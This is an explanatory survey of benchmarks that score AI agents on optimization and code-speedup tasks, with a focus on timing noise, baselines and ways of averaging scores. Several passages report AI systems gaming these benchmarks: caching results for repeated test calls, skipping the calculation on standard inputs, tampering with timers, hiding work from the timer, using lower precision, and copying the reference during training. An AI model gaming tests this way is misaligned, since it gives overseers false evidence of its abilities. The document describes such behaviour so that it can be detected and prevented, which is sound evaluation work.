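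A run can also fail despite good averages. On SVG-EAR, GPT-6 Astra's code was faster than the authors' on every video clip, and its videos were on average closer to what the full calculation would give. It still failed because image quality fell outside the limits on two clips. Most of the runs that outscored the authors' code missed at least one threshold. A patch can also pass without outscoring the authors' code if it narrowly clears every threshold.

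Neither measure covers everything an engineer would care about. In one task, agents redesigned a circuit that decides which data packet a network device sends next. Opus 5.5's circuit got the highest score, but on the largest test it was the biggest of the three circuits that passed, and the scoring ignores size. In another task, about looking up database entries privately, Muse Wonder 1.0 made each lookup much smaller than any other passing agent did, but GPT-6.1 Sol scored slightly higher with a far smaller saving. Mang and colleagues discovered Muse Wonder's larger saving only by reading the code.

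### Why the suites disagree about experts

The table leaves out OPT-BENCH, which has no expert to compare with.

| Suite | Compared with | Feedback before grading | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CO-Bench | Experts with 30 minutes per problem | Up to 64 attempts | 0.84 (experts: 0.80) |
| FrontierCO | Best specialised solvers | Results on a development set | Solvers ahead overall, agents ahead in some cases |
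| HeuriGym | Expert programs from the literature | Ten rounds | 0.62 (experts: 1) |
| FrontierOR, all tasks | Gurobi | Crashes only | 39% (published algorithms: 63%) |
| FrontierOR, 50 hardest | Gurobi | 20 attempts | 78% (published algorithms: 67%) |
| FrontierCS, contest problems | Expert programs | None | 29 (experts: 95) |
| FrontierCS 2 | Code from published papers | A score for every patch | 58% of runs passed |

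Much of the disagreement between CO-Bench and FrontierCO comes from their different baselines. An expert can write a decent heuristic in 30 minutes, but not one that rivals LKH-3. In CO-Bench, the best agent came within 1% of the best known solution, or beat it, on 45% of the test instances, compared with 39% for the experts. The agent did better than the experts, but both often fell well short of the best results in the literature. FrontierCO's much larger instances probably widened the gap further.

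Wang, Hajek and colleagues write that agents trail expert algorithms and commercial solvers on CO-Bench, HeuriGym, ALE-Bench and FrontierOR. On CO-Bench, however, agents beat the human baseline on most problems and scored far higher than Gurobi, a commercial solver. They trail experts there only if "experts" means the people who found the best known solutions.

Gurobi did poorly on CO-Bench largely because of the time limit. It is an exact solver, and ten seconds is often too short for it to find even a valid solution to a large problem. Its programs gave valid solutions to every test instance on only a quarter of the CO-Bench problems. With an hour, Gurobi is strong enough to serve as the reference for all of FrontierOR and for two of FrontierCO's eight problems. Its weak CO-Bench results may also be partly due to how the problems were formulated, since o3-mini drafted the Gurobi programs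 and the researchers then corrected them.

Feedback affects the results about as much as the choice of baseline. On FrontierOR's hardest tasks, agents started below the published algorithms but surpassed them within 20 attempts. The FrontierCS scores of 29 for a model and 95 for an expert compare a first draft that the model had no way to run with a finished program.

CO-Bench, FrontierCO and HeuriGym tested models released by mid-2025, so HeuriGym's 0.62 is weak evidence of what agents can do at the end of 2026. FrontierOR and FrontierCS 2 have the most recent results. In both, the best agents with feedback often beat specialists' published methods, though on a third of the FrontierCS 2 tasks no agent did.

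## Measuring how much faster a program has become

FrontierOR scores a program on both the quality of its solutions and its running time. In a code-speedup task, only the running time counts, as long as the output stays correct. If the reference code takes 12 seconds and the new code takes 3, the speedup is 4. A speedup below 1 means the new code is slower.

Unlike a verifier that counts points on a grid, one that times code does not get the same number every time, because running time also depends on the machine, the inputs and whatever else the computer is doing.

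### What a speedup depends on

*GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) timed the same AI-written changes on three machines, with 16, 32 and 64 processor cores. The speedups often differed considerably because the machines had different processors, caches and memory. For example, a program that splits its work across many cores gains little on a machine with few cores.

The measured speedup also depends on the inputs, since a method that is faster on large inputs may be slower on small ones. An agent can tune its code to the inputs it has seen, so the final timing should use different ones.

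Some tools also compile the code when it first runs, which takes time. Suppose the reference takes 0.1 seconds per call, and the new code takes 0.01 seconds per call after a 2-second compilation. Over a thousand calls, the speedup is 100/12, or about 8.3. For a single call it is 0.1/2.01, or about 0.05, so the new code is about 20 times slower. A benchmark that leaves out the compilation would report a speedup of 10 in both cases. *BROUTE* (2021) compares programming languages on delivery-routing algorithms. On the quickest algorithm, PyPy, which compiles Python code as it runs, was up to almost twice as fast as a similar tool called Numba, but its lead shrank as the inputs grew, possibly because Numba takes longer to compile.

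None of these answers is right for every program, so *SWE-fficiency* (2025), a suite of speedup tasks from public software projects, handles warm-up in each task the way the original developers did when they timed their own improvement.

A benchmark also needs to check the output, since a program can run faster by skipping the work it is supposed to do. The reference program should be carefully written, because almost anyone can speed up careless code.

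### AlgoTune

AlgoTune takes its references from popular software libraries, including SciPy for scientific computing, scikit-learn for machine learning and CVXPY for convex optimization (problems in which any solution that small changes cannot improve is also the best overall). According to Epoch AI, experts in mathematics, physics, computer science and machine learning contributed AlgoTune's 154 tasks, which include compressing files, encrypting data and solving convex optimization problems.

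The agent has a fixed budget for each task. It edits its code, runs it, profiles it to see which parts are slow, and tries again. The software around it checks the results on held-out inputs and keeps the fastest valid version. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the 154 speedups, an average that gives more weight to low values.

Many people use these libraries, so faster code can be useful, but the libraries are not always hard to beat. CVXPY, for example, accepts a wide range of problems, converts each one to a standard form and passes it to a solver. Code written for one type of problem can skip most of the conversion, which saves time without any new mathematics.

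*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) converted more than 80 benchmarks to a common format called Harbor. Its version of AlgoTune gives each program 8 processors and 16 GB of memory. For each task, it times 10 runs of the program on each of 100 instances.

Runs of the reference code alternate with runs of the new code, so that if the computer's speed drifts, both are affected about equally. Suppose the computer slows down halfway through the test, and a program that took 10 seconds now takes 11. If all the reference runs came first, an unchanged program would appear to have a speedup of 10/11, or 0.91.

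Shi and colleagues also tested the timing by submitting the reference code itself, since AlgoTune has no ideal solutions that could serve as a test. A program measured against itself should have a speedup of 1, and the results were close to that. A result of 1.2 would have meant that the procedure favoured one side.

This check provides little evidence about how accurately the procedure times a much faster program. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a suite for speeding up whole applications, ran the same check nine times on a scientific-computing program and got speedups between 0.982 and 1.017. But repeated timings of an optimized version of that program typically varied by 34%, compared with 3.5% for the original. One likely reason is that a small interruption matters more in a short run. A 5-millisecond delay adds 5% to a 100-millisecond run but 50% to a 10-millisecond run.

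### AlgoTune results

Abaskohi, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026), in *SEDIMA*, ran five models on AlgoTune in two evolutionary code-search frameworks, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. Each run could test up to 100 programs. Overall speedups ranged from 1.44 for Qwen 3 Coder to 1.87 for Gemini 3 Pro. Adding a memory of lessons from other problems raised the highest speedup to 1.94.

Most of these figures come from a single run, so the rise from 1.87 to 1.94 could be luck. The stronger evidence is that the memory helped in all ten combinations of model and framework, by 5.5% on average. If it made no difference, all ten would improve only about once in a thousand experiments. (The memory also used extra calls to the model, so some of the gain may come from the additional computation.)

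A high AlgoTune score does not seem to guarantee skill at designing heuristics. GPT-5.4 had the second-lowest AlgoTune score in both frameworks but easily the highest on the ten lite problems of ALE-Bench.

### GSO

GSO compares agents with software developers who have already made the code faster. Shetty and colleagues had a language model search the histories of public projects for changes that seemed to improve speed, and write tests that timed the code before and after each one. They kept changes with clear gains on several tests and reviewed them by hand. This left 102 tasks from ten projects, 70 of them from NumPy and pandas, Python libraries for numerical computing and data analysis. The developers had typically edited about 108 lines per task.

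The agent receives the code as it was before the improvement, along with one of the performance tests, and has three hours to write a patch, or set of changes. The patch must pass the correctness checks and satisfy

n / (a₁/h₁ + … + aₙ/hₙ) ≥ 0.95,

where aᵢ is the running time of the agent's version on test i, hᵢ is that of the developer's version, and n is the number of tests. This is again a harmonic mean, which stops a huge gain on one test from hiding a slowdown on another.

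Suppose there is only one test, and the original code takes 10 seconds on it while the developer's version takes 4. The agent passes if its version takes no more than 4.21 seconds. A patch that cuts the running time to 4.5 seconds fails, even though it makes the code more than twice as fast, and a patch that takes 2 seconds gets no more credit than one that takes 4.

OPT@K is the share of tasks on which at least one of K attempts passes. In the first experiments, in May 2025, no model reached 5% on OPT@1. The best model, Claude 4.0, wrote correct patches for 70% of the tasks, but few were fast enough. By the end of April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 41.2%.

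Because both versions run on the same machine, the comparison cancels out much of the effect of hardware. Shetty and colleagues found that OPT@K was the same on all three of their machines as long as each task had enough computing resources, even though the raw speedups differed.

### When the developers' own patches fail

The developers' patches set the standard, so they should all pass, but only 89 of 102 did when Shi and colleagues submitted them in Harbor. They attribute the other 13 failures to timing variance, as those patches were not faster than the baseline in every run.

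Timing may not explain all 13 failures. In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) replayed the developers' patches from three suites three times on each of four types of cloud machine. Four GSO tasks had replays that could not finish for reasons other than timing, such as a missing data file or a processor instruction that some machines lack.

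| Suite | Tasks | Patch faster than original code in all 12 replays | Patch met the suite's own standard in all 12 | Median change in running time | Typical variation between replays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 | −54.20% | 3.81 percentage points |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 | −0.03% | 1.41 percentage points |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 | −56.04% | 2.41 percentage points |

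A suite's "own standard" is the rule used to select its tasks. For most GSO tasks, it requires a speedup of at least 1.2 on every test, so a patch can fall short of it and still be clearly useful.

SWE-Perf had the least variation but by far the worst results, because most of its patches barely changed the running time. Its tests came from the projects' ordinary unit tests, which may not have put enough load on the improved code. SWE-fficiency had excluded tasks with unsteady timings, and the rest varied by less than 0.5% between runs, but 87 of its patches still missed the suite's standard at least once when Chen and colleagues changed machines.

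### What a small lead means

In GSO, a developer's patch typically cuts the running time to about 46% of the original. Variation of 3.8 percentage points is about 8% of that, more than the 5% leeway in the pass mark. Some of this variation comes from switching between types of machine, which would matter less if the agent's and developer's patches were both run on the same type. But a patch about as fast as the developer's could still pass in one run and fail in the next.

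Each GSO task is worth 0.98 percentage points. On the April 2026 leaderboard, GPT-5.2 came second with 28 tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 third with 27. A one-task lead means very little when 13 of the developers' own patches can fail in a rerun. Opus 4.6's lead is more convincing because it solved 42 tasks, and it would still be one task ahead of GPT-5.2 even if 13 of those were lucky passes on tasks that GPT-5.2 failed.

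Rankings by raw speed can be even less stable. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) compares AI-written solutions with human solutions to the same problems. When the researchers reran unchanged code on their own machines, a solution could fall from around the top 30% to around the bottom 30%.

Harbor-Index, a set of 82 difficult tasks that Shi and colleagues selected from their collection, has a particularly fragile pass mark. On tasks with a continuous score, such as those from AlgoTune and GSO, an agent must beat the best score observed so far, truncated to five decimal places. The timing errors described above are much larger than this precision, so rerunning the same program could turn a pass into a failure.

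### Where the time savings come from

A better algorithm can do the same job in fewer steps. On one GSO task, OpenAI's o4-mini changed how a program reads image files so that it loaded only the essential information instead of decompressing every frame. This reduced the number of steps from roughly n² to roughly n, where n is the size of the input. For an input ten times as large, the old code needs about 100 times as many steps and the new code about 10 times as many. The model's solution was better than the developer's, which only added a simple check.

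Moving code to a compiled language, such as C, or using a different library can make the same steps run faster. NumPy's developers did both when they replaced a Python routine for multiplying vectors with one in C that calls BLAS, a set of linear-algebra routines. About 60% of GSO's tasks require changes outside Python, and early models succeeded on these much less often. With ten attempts per task, o4-mini succeeded on 21% of the Python-only tasks and 4% of the others.

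Caching saves time by storing results for reuse. This is good engineering if users often repeat the same calculation, but worthless if only the benchmark does. Models could tell from some early GSO tests that a function would be called repeatedly with the same inputs, so they stored its output, and Shetty and colleagues changed the tests. Shetty and Jain (2025) later added an AI reviewer because the gains from many patches were still fake, and GSO now publishes a second score that penalises the patches the reviewer catches.

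Of these sources, only a better algorithm can be a scientific discovery, and only if nobody knew it before. Rewriting a known method in C may save a company a lot of money, but the method is the same. Even o4-mini's improvement applied the familiar idea of reading only the part of a file that you need.

In AlgoTune and GSO scores, a fivefold speedup from switching to C counts as much as one from a new algorithm. Timing the code on increasingly large inputs would help distinguish the two, because the gain from a compiled language usually levels off, while the gain from an algorithm that needs n steps instead of n² keeps growing. Someone still has to read the code and search the literature to find out whether the algorithm is new.

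An AI patch can also use the right kind of improvement and still be slower than the developer's. Chen and colleagues examined 66 tasks from GSO and SWE-fficiency on which none of ten public AI submissions matched the developer's speed. GPT-5.5 classified the developer's patch as mainly a better algorithm in 31 of them. In 21 of those 31, the best AI patch also relied on a better algorithm but was still slower. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents often have a useful idea but do not apply it widely or carefully enough.

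## Measuring speed on GPU kernels

A GPU kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor (GPU), where many threads each do part of the same calculation. Kernels do the heavy arithmetic in AI models, such as multiplying matrices, so faster kernels make a model cheaper to train and run.

Good kernels take a long time to write. FlashAttention, an efficient kernel for the central calculation in language models, came out five years after the Transformer, the model design it speeds up. A version adapted to NVIDIA's Hopper chips came out two years after the chips did. *KernelBench* gives the example of a researcher whose promising new design runs five times slower than the standard one until someone spends weeks writing kernels for it.

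Much of the difficulty comes from memory. A GPU has a little fast memory and a lot of slow memory. Suppose a program multiplies two matrices, adds a constant to each entry and replaces negative entries with zero. If three separate kernels do this, each of the first two writes its result to slow memory, and the next one reads it back. A fused kernel does all three steps while the numbers are still in fast memory. The best way to arrange the work depends on the chip, the size of the matrices and the number format.

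### KernelBench and fast_p

*KernelBench* gives a model a PyTorch program, and the model must write a faster one that computes the same thing. Its 250 main tasks fall into three levels: 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations that a programmer could fuse, and 50 complete neural networks. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) also lists a fourth KernelBench level of 20 "aspirational" tasks, which the scores below exclude.

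The model can write kernels for any part of the program and leave the rest to PyTorch. To count as correct, the new program must match the reference's output, within a small tolerance, on five sets of random inputs of a fixed shape, such as a 256 × 131,072 matrix.

The main score is the share of tasks on which the new code is both correct and more than p times as fast as the reference:

fast_p = (number of tasks with a correct answer and a speedup above p) / (number of tasks).

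Suppose a model attempts ten tasks. Three of its programs give wrong answers, including one that runs 50 times as fast as the reference. The other seven are correct, with speedups of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6 and 2.5. All seven count towards fast_0, so it is 70%. Four are faster than the reference, so fast_1 is 40%. Two have speedups above 1.5 and one above 2, so fast_1.5 is 20% and fast_2 is 10%. If the best speedup were 25 instead of 2.5, none of these figures would change.

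In February 2025, DeepSeek R1 had a fast_1 of 12% on single operations, 36% on sequences and 2% on complete networks. After ten rounds of feedback with error messages and timings, these rose to 43%, 72% and 18%. One of the largest early gains came from multiplication by a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere off the diagonal. A model's kernel skipped the zeros and scaled each row, which made it 13 times as fast as PyTorch.

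Researchers also use the benchmark to train models. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 180 of the tasks and tested it on 100 others, 80 of them newly written. When the model had 16 attempts of eight rounds each, training raised the share of tasks it solved correctly from 56% to 82% and its mean speedup from 0.53 to 1.10, with unsolved tasks counted as zero. Such training makes scoring faults more serious, because the model learns to do whatever scores well.

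### Small inputs and a slow reference

Launching a kernel takes a roughly fixed time, however little work the kernel does. Suppose a launch takes 10 microseconds. A reference that launches three kernels, each doing 1 microsecond of work, takes 33 microseconds. A fused kernel that does the same work after a single launch takes 13 microseconds, a speedup of about 2.5. If the inputs are so large that each step takes 1,000 microseconds, the times are 3,030 and 3,010 microseconds, and the speedup almost disappears.

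Overhead of this sort can make a nominally faster reference easier to beat. PyTorch has a compiled mode that fuses operations automatically, but its overhead made it slower than the ordinary mode on some of KernelBench's small tasks. On single operations, R1's fast_1 was 12% against ordinary PyTorch and 38% against the compiled version. A later revision, KernelBench v0.1, has larger inputs.

*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found a bigger problem in the reference's settings. Recent NVIDIA GPUs have Tensor Cores, special circuits for multiplying matrices. PyTorch users can turn them on for ordinary 32-bit numbers with one line of code, which slightly reduces precision. KernelBench's reference leaves them off, so a submission can appear much faster just by using them.

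Zhang and colleagues turned on Tensor Cores for the reference and added stricter correctness tests. In May 2026 they tested seven models, keeping the fastest correct program from five attempts at each task. GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 under the old rules to 0.88 under the new ones. On sequences of operations, changing the reference alone reduced its average speedup from 1.67 to 0.88.

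| Model | Average speedup on correctly solved tasks | Tasks solved correctly | Tasks solved faster than PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 98.4% | 53.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.80 | 90.7% | 51.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.61 | 89.9% | 39.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.60 | 87.9% | 42.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.57 | 94.3% | 40.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.48 | 96.8% | 42.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.47 | 93.5% | 40.9% |

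The averages are geometric means, so speedups of 2 and 0.5 average to 1. GPT-5.5 beat PyTorch on just over half of the tasks, but its losses on the others outweighed those gains.

This result doesn't rule out that AI can beat PyTorch, because the models had to answer without running their code and the result also depends on the number format. With a 16-bit format for which PyTorch uses Tensor Cores by default, GPT-5.5 averaged a speedup of 1.63 on sequences of operations. However, Zhang and colleagues used PyTorch's ordinary mode, and they expect the compiled mode to be harder to beat on sequences and complete networks. Some of the speed also came with higher peak memory use, which KernelBench doesn't measure and which occurred in 28% of GPT-5.5's correct kernels.

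Research teams have also changed other rules. *The FM Agent* (2025) tightened the numerical tolerance from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ and increased the number of timed runs from 10 to 128, while Baronio and colleagues accepted only kernels written in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform. Published KernelBench scores are therefore often not comparable.

### Wrong answers that pass

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks for AI agents and estimated that KernelBench overstated the share of correct kernels by 31 percentage points. According to Zhang and colleagues, the estimate is for single operations and comes from extra test cases written by a language model.

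Zhu and colleagues blame incomplete testing. KernelBench changes the random numbers between tests but not the input's shape. A kernel that processes numbers in blocks of 256 works on an array of 1,024, but on an array of 1,000 it needs extra code for the last, incomplete block. A computer can also store a table in memory row by row or column by column, and a kernel written for one layout may read the other in the wrong order.

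More tests with random inputs would not have helped much. KernelBench checked 100 kernels with five random inputs and then with 100, and each kernel got the same result both times.

Zhang and colleagues changed the input values instead. The standard inputs lay between 0 and 1, so they also tested each kernel with the inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. The negative inputs exposed the most failures. One GPT-5.5 program skipped its calculation on inputs like the standard ones, which made it appear 374 times faster. On single operations, the new tests cut GPT-5.5's average speedup from 1.37 to 1.17, measured before the change of reference. Zhang and colleagues also removed three tasks whose correct output was zero for any input.

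The shapes were deliberately kept fixed because KernelBench's tasks specify the size, and programmers often write a kernel for one exact size. A kernel that fails on another shape or layout may still be useful in the program it was written for. The 31-point estimate is therefore stronger evidence that KernelBench overstated how general the kernels were than that nearly a third of them were useless.

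### Speedups without faster work

Some submissions get a better time without doing the required work any faster, as with the GSO patches that stored results between repeated calls. When Lin and colleagues at NVIDIA ran an AI agent on their kernel benchmark, SOL-ExecBench, they rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5%, for this. The most common fault, in 6.4% of submissions, was arithmetic at a lower precision than the task required. Another 3.3% interfered with the timing functions, 2.5% moved work to where the timer did not record it, and 1.6% reused stored answers.

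The benchmark caught these submissions by running each program in a separate process, giving it fresh inputs, checking that the timing functions were unchanged and using tighter tolerances. A language model also reads the code, and a person reviews any program that might become a new baseline, because new tricks still appear. The rejection rate counts only the submissions these defences caught, so the true rate of cheating may be higher. The defences also rule out some legitimate techniques, such as running several streams of GPU work at once.

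Baronio and colleagues found that such behaviour was common during training, including programs that copied the reference instead of implementing a kernel. They added strict automatic rules against it. A smaller model they tried to train gamed the score and never learned the task.

False speedups seem much rarer among the kernels that passed the stricter tests in KernelBench-Verified. Two language models read the 453 kernels that were still faster than PyTorch, and six were flagged by both. Human reviewers cleared two of these, leaving four, or 0.9% of the 453. This is an underestimate if either model correctly flagged a kernel that the other missed.

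### Hardware limits as the reference

Even an honest speedup says little about how much faster the code could still become. SOL-ExecBench therefore estimates the shortest time the hardware would allow. Its 235 tasks come from 124 AI models, and the target is NVIDIA's B200 GPU. The limit, which Lin and colleagues call the speed of light (SOL), is

T_SOL = max(arithmetic operations / peak operations per second, bytes moved / peak bytes per second).

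The limit is the larger of the times needed for arithmetic and for moving data, because a GPU can do both simultaneously. One task, for example, has to move about 126 megabytes, which takes about 0.016 milliseconds at 8 terabytes per second. Its arithmetic takes 0.06 milliseconds at full speed, so the limit is 0.06 milliseconds.

If T_b is the baseline's running time and T_k is the new kernel's, the score for a correct kernel is

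S = (T_b − T_SOL) / ((T_k − T_SOL) + (T_b − T_SOL)).

A kernel that only matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. A kernel that gives wrong answers scores 0. Suppose two kernels each reduce the running time from 100 microseconds to 50, a speedup of 2, but the limit is 50 microseconds for the first and 5 for the second. The first scores 1 because it can't be made any faster. The second scores 95/(45 + 95), or about 0.68, because it could still be ten times as fast.

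NVIDIA's agent reached a median score of 0.732 against the PyTorch reference. By the formula, the median kernel closed about 63% of the gap between PyTorch and the limit. The agent could use only PyTorch and standard Python packages, so hand-written kernels might close more of the gap.

Lin and colleagues then made the agent's solutions the new baseline. The same kernels would score 0.5 against this baseline, so scores from before and after the change are not comparable. Whatever the baseline, a score near 1 is strong evidence that little room for improvement remains. A low score does not prove that much room remains, because the calculated limit may be unreachable in practice, for example when the GPU slows down to stay within its power budget. The limit can also be too high, because the calculation uses the shapes of the inputs but not their values, and some values allow shortcuts. A time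 below the limit triggers a review of both the calculation and the kernel.

*CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) applies the same scoring formula to Huawei's Ascend chips, which need different code from NVIDIA's. An Ascend chip has six kinds of unit that can work at the same time, so the limit is the time the busiest one needs when the work is arranged as well as possible. Moving data is the bottleneck in 63% of the test cases.

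The benchmark covers 53 operations, each with 20 public cases and 80 hidden ones. The cases vary in shape and number format and include extreme values. At least half of the public cases have sizes that don't fit neatly into the chip's memory transfers. This makes it hard to score well with a kernel that works only on one convenient input.

Each operation is scored out of 100. Code that compiles earns 20 points, and each correct case adds its share of 30 points for correctness and of up to 50 points for speed. A kernel can score 75 by being always correct and exactly as fast as the baseline (20 + 30 + 25), or by reaching the hardware limit on 11 of every 16 cases and giving wrong answers on the rest. A score close to 100 requires both correctness and speed. When Gao and colleagues introduced the benchmark in July 2026, they had no results for AI agents, and its public leaderboard was still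 in preparation.

### Kernels inside a full framework

A kernel that passes every test in isolation can still make an AI model worse. *RealisticTritonBench* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tests kernels inside the software that uses them. Its 31 tasks come from changes that developers made to PyTorch and to vLLM and SGLang, two systems for running language models. The kernels are written in Triton, a Python-based language for GPU programming.

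To succeed, an AI-written kernel must do as well as the developers' version on the unit tests, which check the kernel by itself. A language model that uses it must also do no worse on a standard benchmark. Finally, the kernel must not noticeably slow the model down, which means a speedup of at least 0.98 relative to the developers' version, both for the wait before the first token and for the time per token after that.

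On average, the five models tested passed all the unit tests on 43% of tasks but fully succeeded on only 19%. In one failure, the AI's kernel added up partial results in a varying order and rounded them differently from the original. Computers round after each addition, so the order slightly affects the sum. These tiny errors built up over dozens of layers and thousands of tokens until the language model did worse on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Huang and colleagues argue that a unit test could hardly have caught this, because the acceptable error depends on the model and how people use it.

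Testing the whole system also makes it harder to fake a speedup. A separate program measures the time from sending a request to receiving the response, which includes any work that a kernel is written to hide from a timer. A kernel that returns stored or incorrect results is likely to cause errors in the model's later calculations.

The disadvantage is that the timing is less sensitive to the kernel's speed. If a kernel accounts for 5% of the total running time, doubling its speed makes the whole system less than 3% faster. Such a kernel could also be 40% slower than the developers' version and still pass the speed test. Success is good evidence that the kernel could replace the developers' version in that system, but not that it is faster.

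Qwen3.5 did best, with eight successes out of 31, while GPT-5.4 had five. A gap of three tasks is weak evidence that Qwen3.5 is better. The type of task made a clearer difference. The models succeeded on 23% of attempts to optimize an existing Triton kernel and 31% of attempts to fix or extend one, but only 5% of attempts to write one from scratch. All five models date from March 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do considerably better.

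## Combining many task scores into one number

A suite may measure routes by length, point sets by size and programs by running time. These quantities have no common unit, so the suite has to convert each result to a unitless number before combining them. The usual choices are a ratio to a reference (relative quality or speedup), a rank among competitors (the basis of ALE-Bench's average performance) and a pass mark (as in KernelBench's fast_p).

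Suppose agent A speeds up four programs by factors of 100, 1, 1 and 1, while agent B makes all four twice as fast. B wins by rank, because it does better on three of the four tasks. B also wins, four passes to one, if passing a task requires a 1.5-fold speedup, but A wins, one to none, if passing requires a tenfold speedup. Dolan and Moré, in *Benchmarking Optimization Software with Performance Profiles*, point out that ranks stop a few tasks from dominating the result but lose the size of each improvement. Ratios keep the size, but the result then depends on the averaging method.

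### Three means and two winners

For speedups s₁ to sₙ, the three common means are

arithmetic = (s₁ + … + sₙ) / n,

geometric = (s₁ × … × sₙ)^(1/n),

harmonic = n / (1/s₁ + … + 1/sₙ).

| Mean | Agent A (100, 1, 1, 1) | Agent B (2, 2, 2, 2) | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 25.75 | 2 | A |
| Geometric | 3.16 | 2 | A |
| Harmonic | 1.33 | 2 | B |

With the arithmetic mean, raising a speedup from 100 to 101 on one task adds as much to the score as raising it from 1 to 2 on another, although the first change cuts the task's current running time by about 1% and the second cuts it by half. With the geometric mean, doubling the speed on any task raises the score by the same factor. The harmonic mean depends on the fraction of the original running time that remains on each task, so increasing an already large speedup hardly changes it. For example, if a system has speedups of 100, 1, 1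 and 1 on four tasks, raising the 100 to a million would increase its harmonic mean only from 1.329 to 1.333, but its geometric mean from 3.16 to 31.6.

The harmonic mean has a simple meaning when all the programs originally took the same time. If each took 100 seconds, A's versions take 1 + 100 + 100 + 100 = 301 seconds in total. The speedup for the whole job is 400/301, or 1.33, which is A's harmonic mean. B needs 200 seconds, for a speedup of 2. In general, if program i originally took bᵢ seconds, the ratio of total times is

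(b₁ + … + bₙ) / (b₁/s₁ + … + bₙ/sₙ),

a harmonic mean in which each program counts in proportion to its original running time. If A's fast program had originally taken 1,000 seconds and the others 100 each, A would cut the total from 1,300 seconds to 310. That is a speedup of 4.2, and A would beat B.

*Towards a Statistical Methodology to Evaluate Program Speedups and their Optimisation Techniques* (2009) rejects the unweighted geometric, arithmetic and harmonic means. It rules out the geometric mean because the speedups are on separate programs, not successive speedups of the same one. It rejects the other two because they ignore running times. For example, a speedup of 1.05 on a three-day program saves over three hours, while a speedup of 3 on a three-second program saves two seconds. In a textbook-style comparison of two computers on 12 programs, from *Evaluación y modelado del rendimiento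 de los sistemas informáticos* (2025), the ranking depends on which mean is used. The geometric means are almost equal (9.60 and 9.59), but the second computer has the higher arithmetic mean and the first has the higher harmonic mean. The first also finishes the full set of programs sooner, in 2,010 seconds against 2,166.

A program's running time in a benchmark is often a poor measure of its importance. Nematallah (2026), in *One Mean Can't Rule Them All*, gives the example of two programs in a standard processor benchmark that take 503 and 113 seconds on one machine. Nobody thinks the first is 4.5 times as important, so Nematallah recommends the geometric mean for such suites.

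Another advantage of the geometric mean is that changing the reference cannot change the ranking. This is because, as *Guidelines for Experimental Algorithmics in Network Analysis* (2019) notes, the geometric mean of the speedups equals the ratio of the geometric means of the running times. Suppose program X takes 1 second on one task and 10 on another, and program Y takes 10 and 1. With X as the reference, Y's speedups are 0.1 and 10, and their arithmetic mean is 5.05. With Y as the reference, X also averages 5.05, so each program appears to be about five times as fast as the other. The geometric mean is 1 with either reference.

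The choice of reference can also change rankings based on the harmonic mean. In an earlier version of *Accelerate Bench*, GPT-6 Astra had the highest harmonic mean speedup over the starting programs, but Tencent's Hy4-Preview came first when the reference was the best speedup any agent had achieved on each task.

A high geometric mean can hide a bad result. Shetty and colleagues give the example of speedups of 0.1 and 1,000, which have a geometric mean of 10 although one test became ten times slower. For GSO, they chose the harmonic mean, which is 0.2 here. But the harmonic mean can also hide a slowdown, since speedups of 0.75 and 1,000 have a harmonic mean of 1.5. Ruling out slowdowns requires checking each test separately.

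### The Endless Exam's total

The Endless Exam's overall score is 100 times the arithmetic mean of 69 uncapped ratios, so each unit of relative quality adds 100/69, or about 1.45, points. A relative quality of 9 on one instance adds about 13 points, as much as matching the reference on nine instances.

GPT-6 Astra got that 9 with tools, for its trifference code of length 64. Claude Opus 5.5 got 27 on the same instance, worth 39 points. Using Zhang's results, one can divide up Opus's lead of 180.06 to 143.16:

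| Instances | Opus's lead over Astra, in points |
|---|---|
| Trifference code of length 64 | +26.1 |
| Ten Heilbronn problems | +11.6 |
| The other 58 | −0.8 |
| Total | +36.9 |

Astra was also slightly closer to the 30 published records, averaging 0.998 to Opus's 0.985. Opus stays ahead if any single family is left out, but without both the trifference and Heilbronn families, Astra leads by 118.9 to 118.0. Opus's lead on the full set also depends on which mean is used. It is 26% by arithmetic mean and only a few percent by geometric mean, and the two are nearly level by harmonic mean.

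Families also differ in size. The exam has ten Heilbronn instances and three cap-set instances, so Heilbronn problems count more than three times as much. One remedy is to average within each family and then across the fourteen families. This gives Opus 171.6 and Astra 135.0, almost the same gap as before. Heilbronn now counts for half as much, but each trifference instance counts for more because that family has only four. The code of length 64 alone now accounts for 32 points of Opus's lead. Equal family weights stop an author from increasing a family's weight by adding instances, but they don't limit outliers. A cap or a geometric mean works better for those.

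### Wrong answers

The exam scores invalid answers as zero, so they are easy to include in an arithmetic mean. An agent that always reaches 0.8 gets the same average as one that reaches 1 on 80% of tasks and fails the rest. Comparing two runs only on tasks where both gave valid answers separates answer quality from the share of valid answers. GPT-5.6 Luna gave valid answers to 45 instances both with and without tools, and its average on these rose from 0.50 without tools to 1.32 with them. Tools therefore improved its constructions as well as helping it produce valid ones. HeuriGym's Quality-Yield Index deals with the same problem by combining quality and the share of valid answers in one formula.

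A score of zero on any task makes the geometric mean zero, and the harmonic mean can't be computed because it would require dividing by zero. Suites that use either mean need a separate rule for scoring failed tasks.

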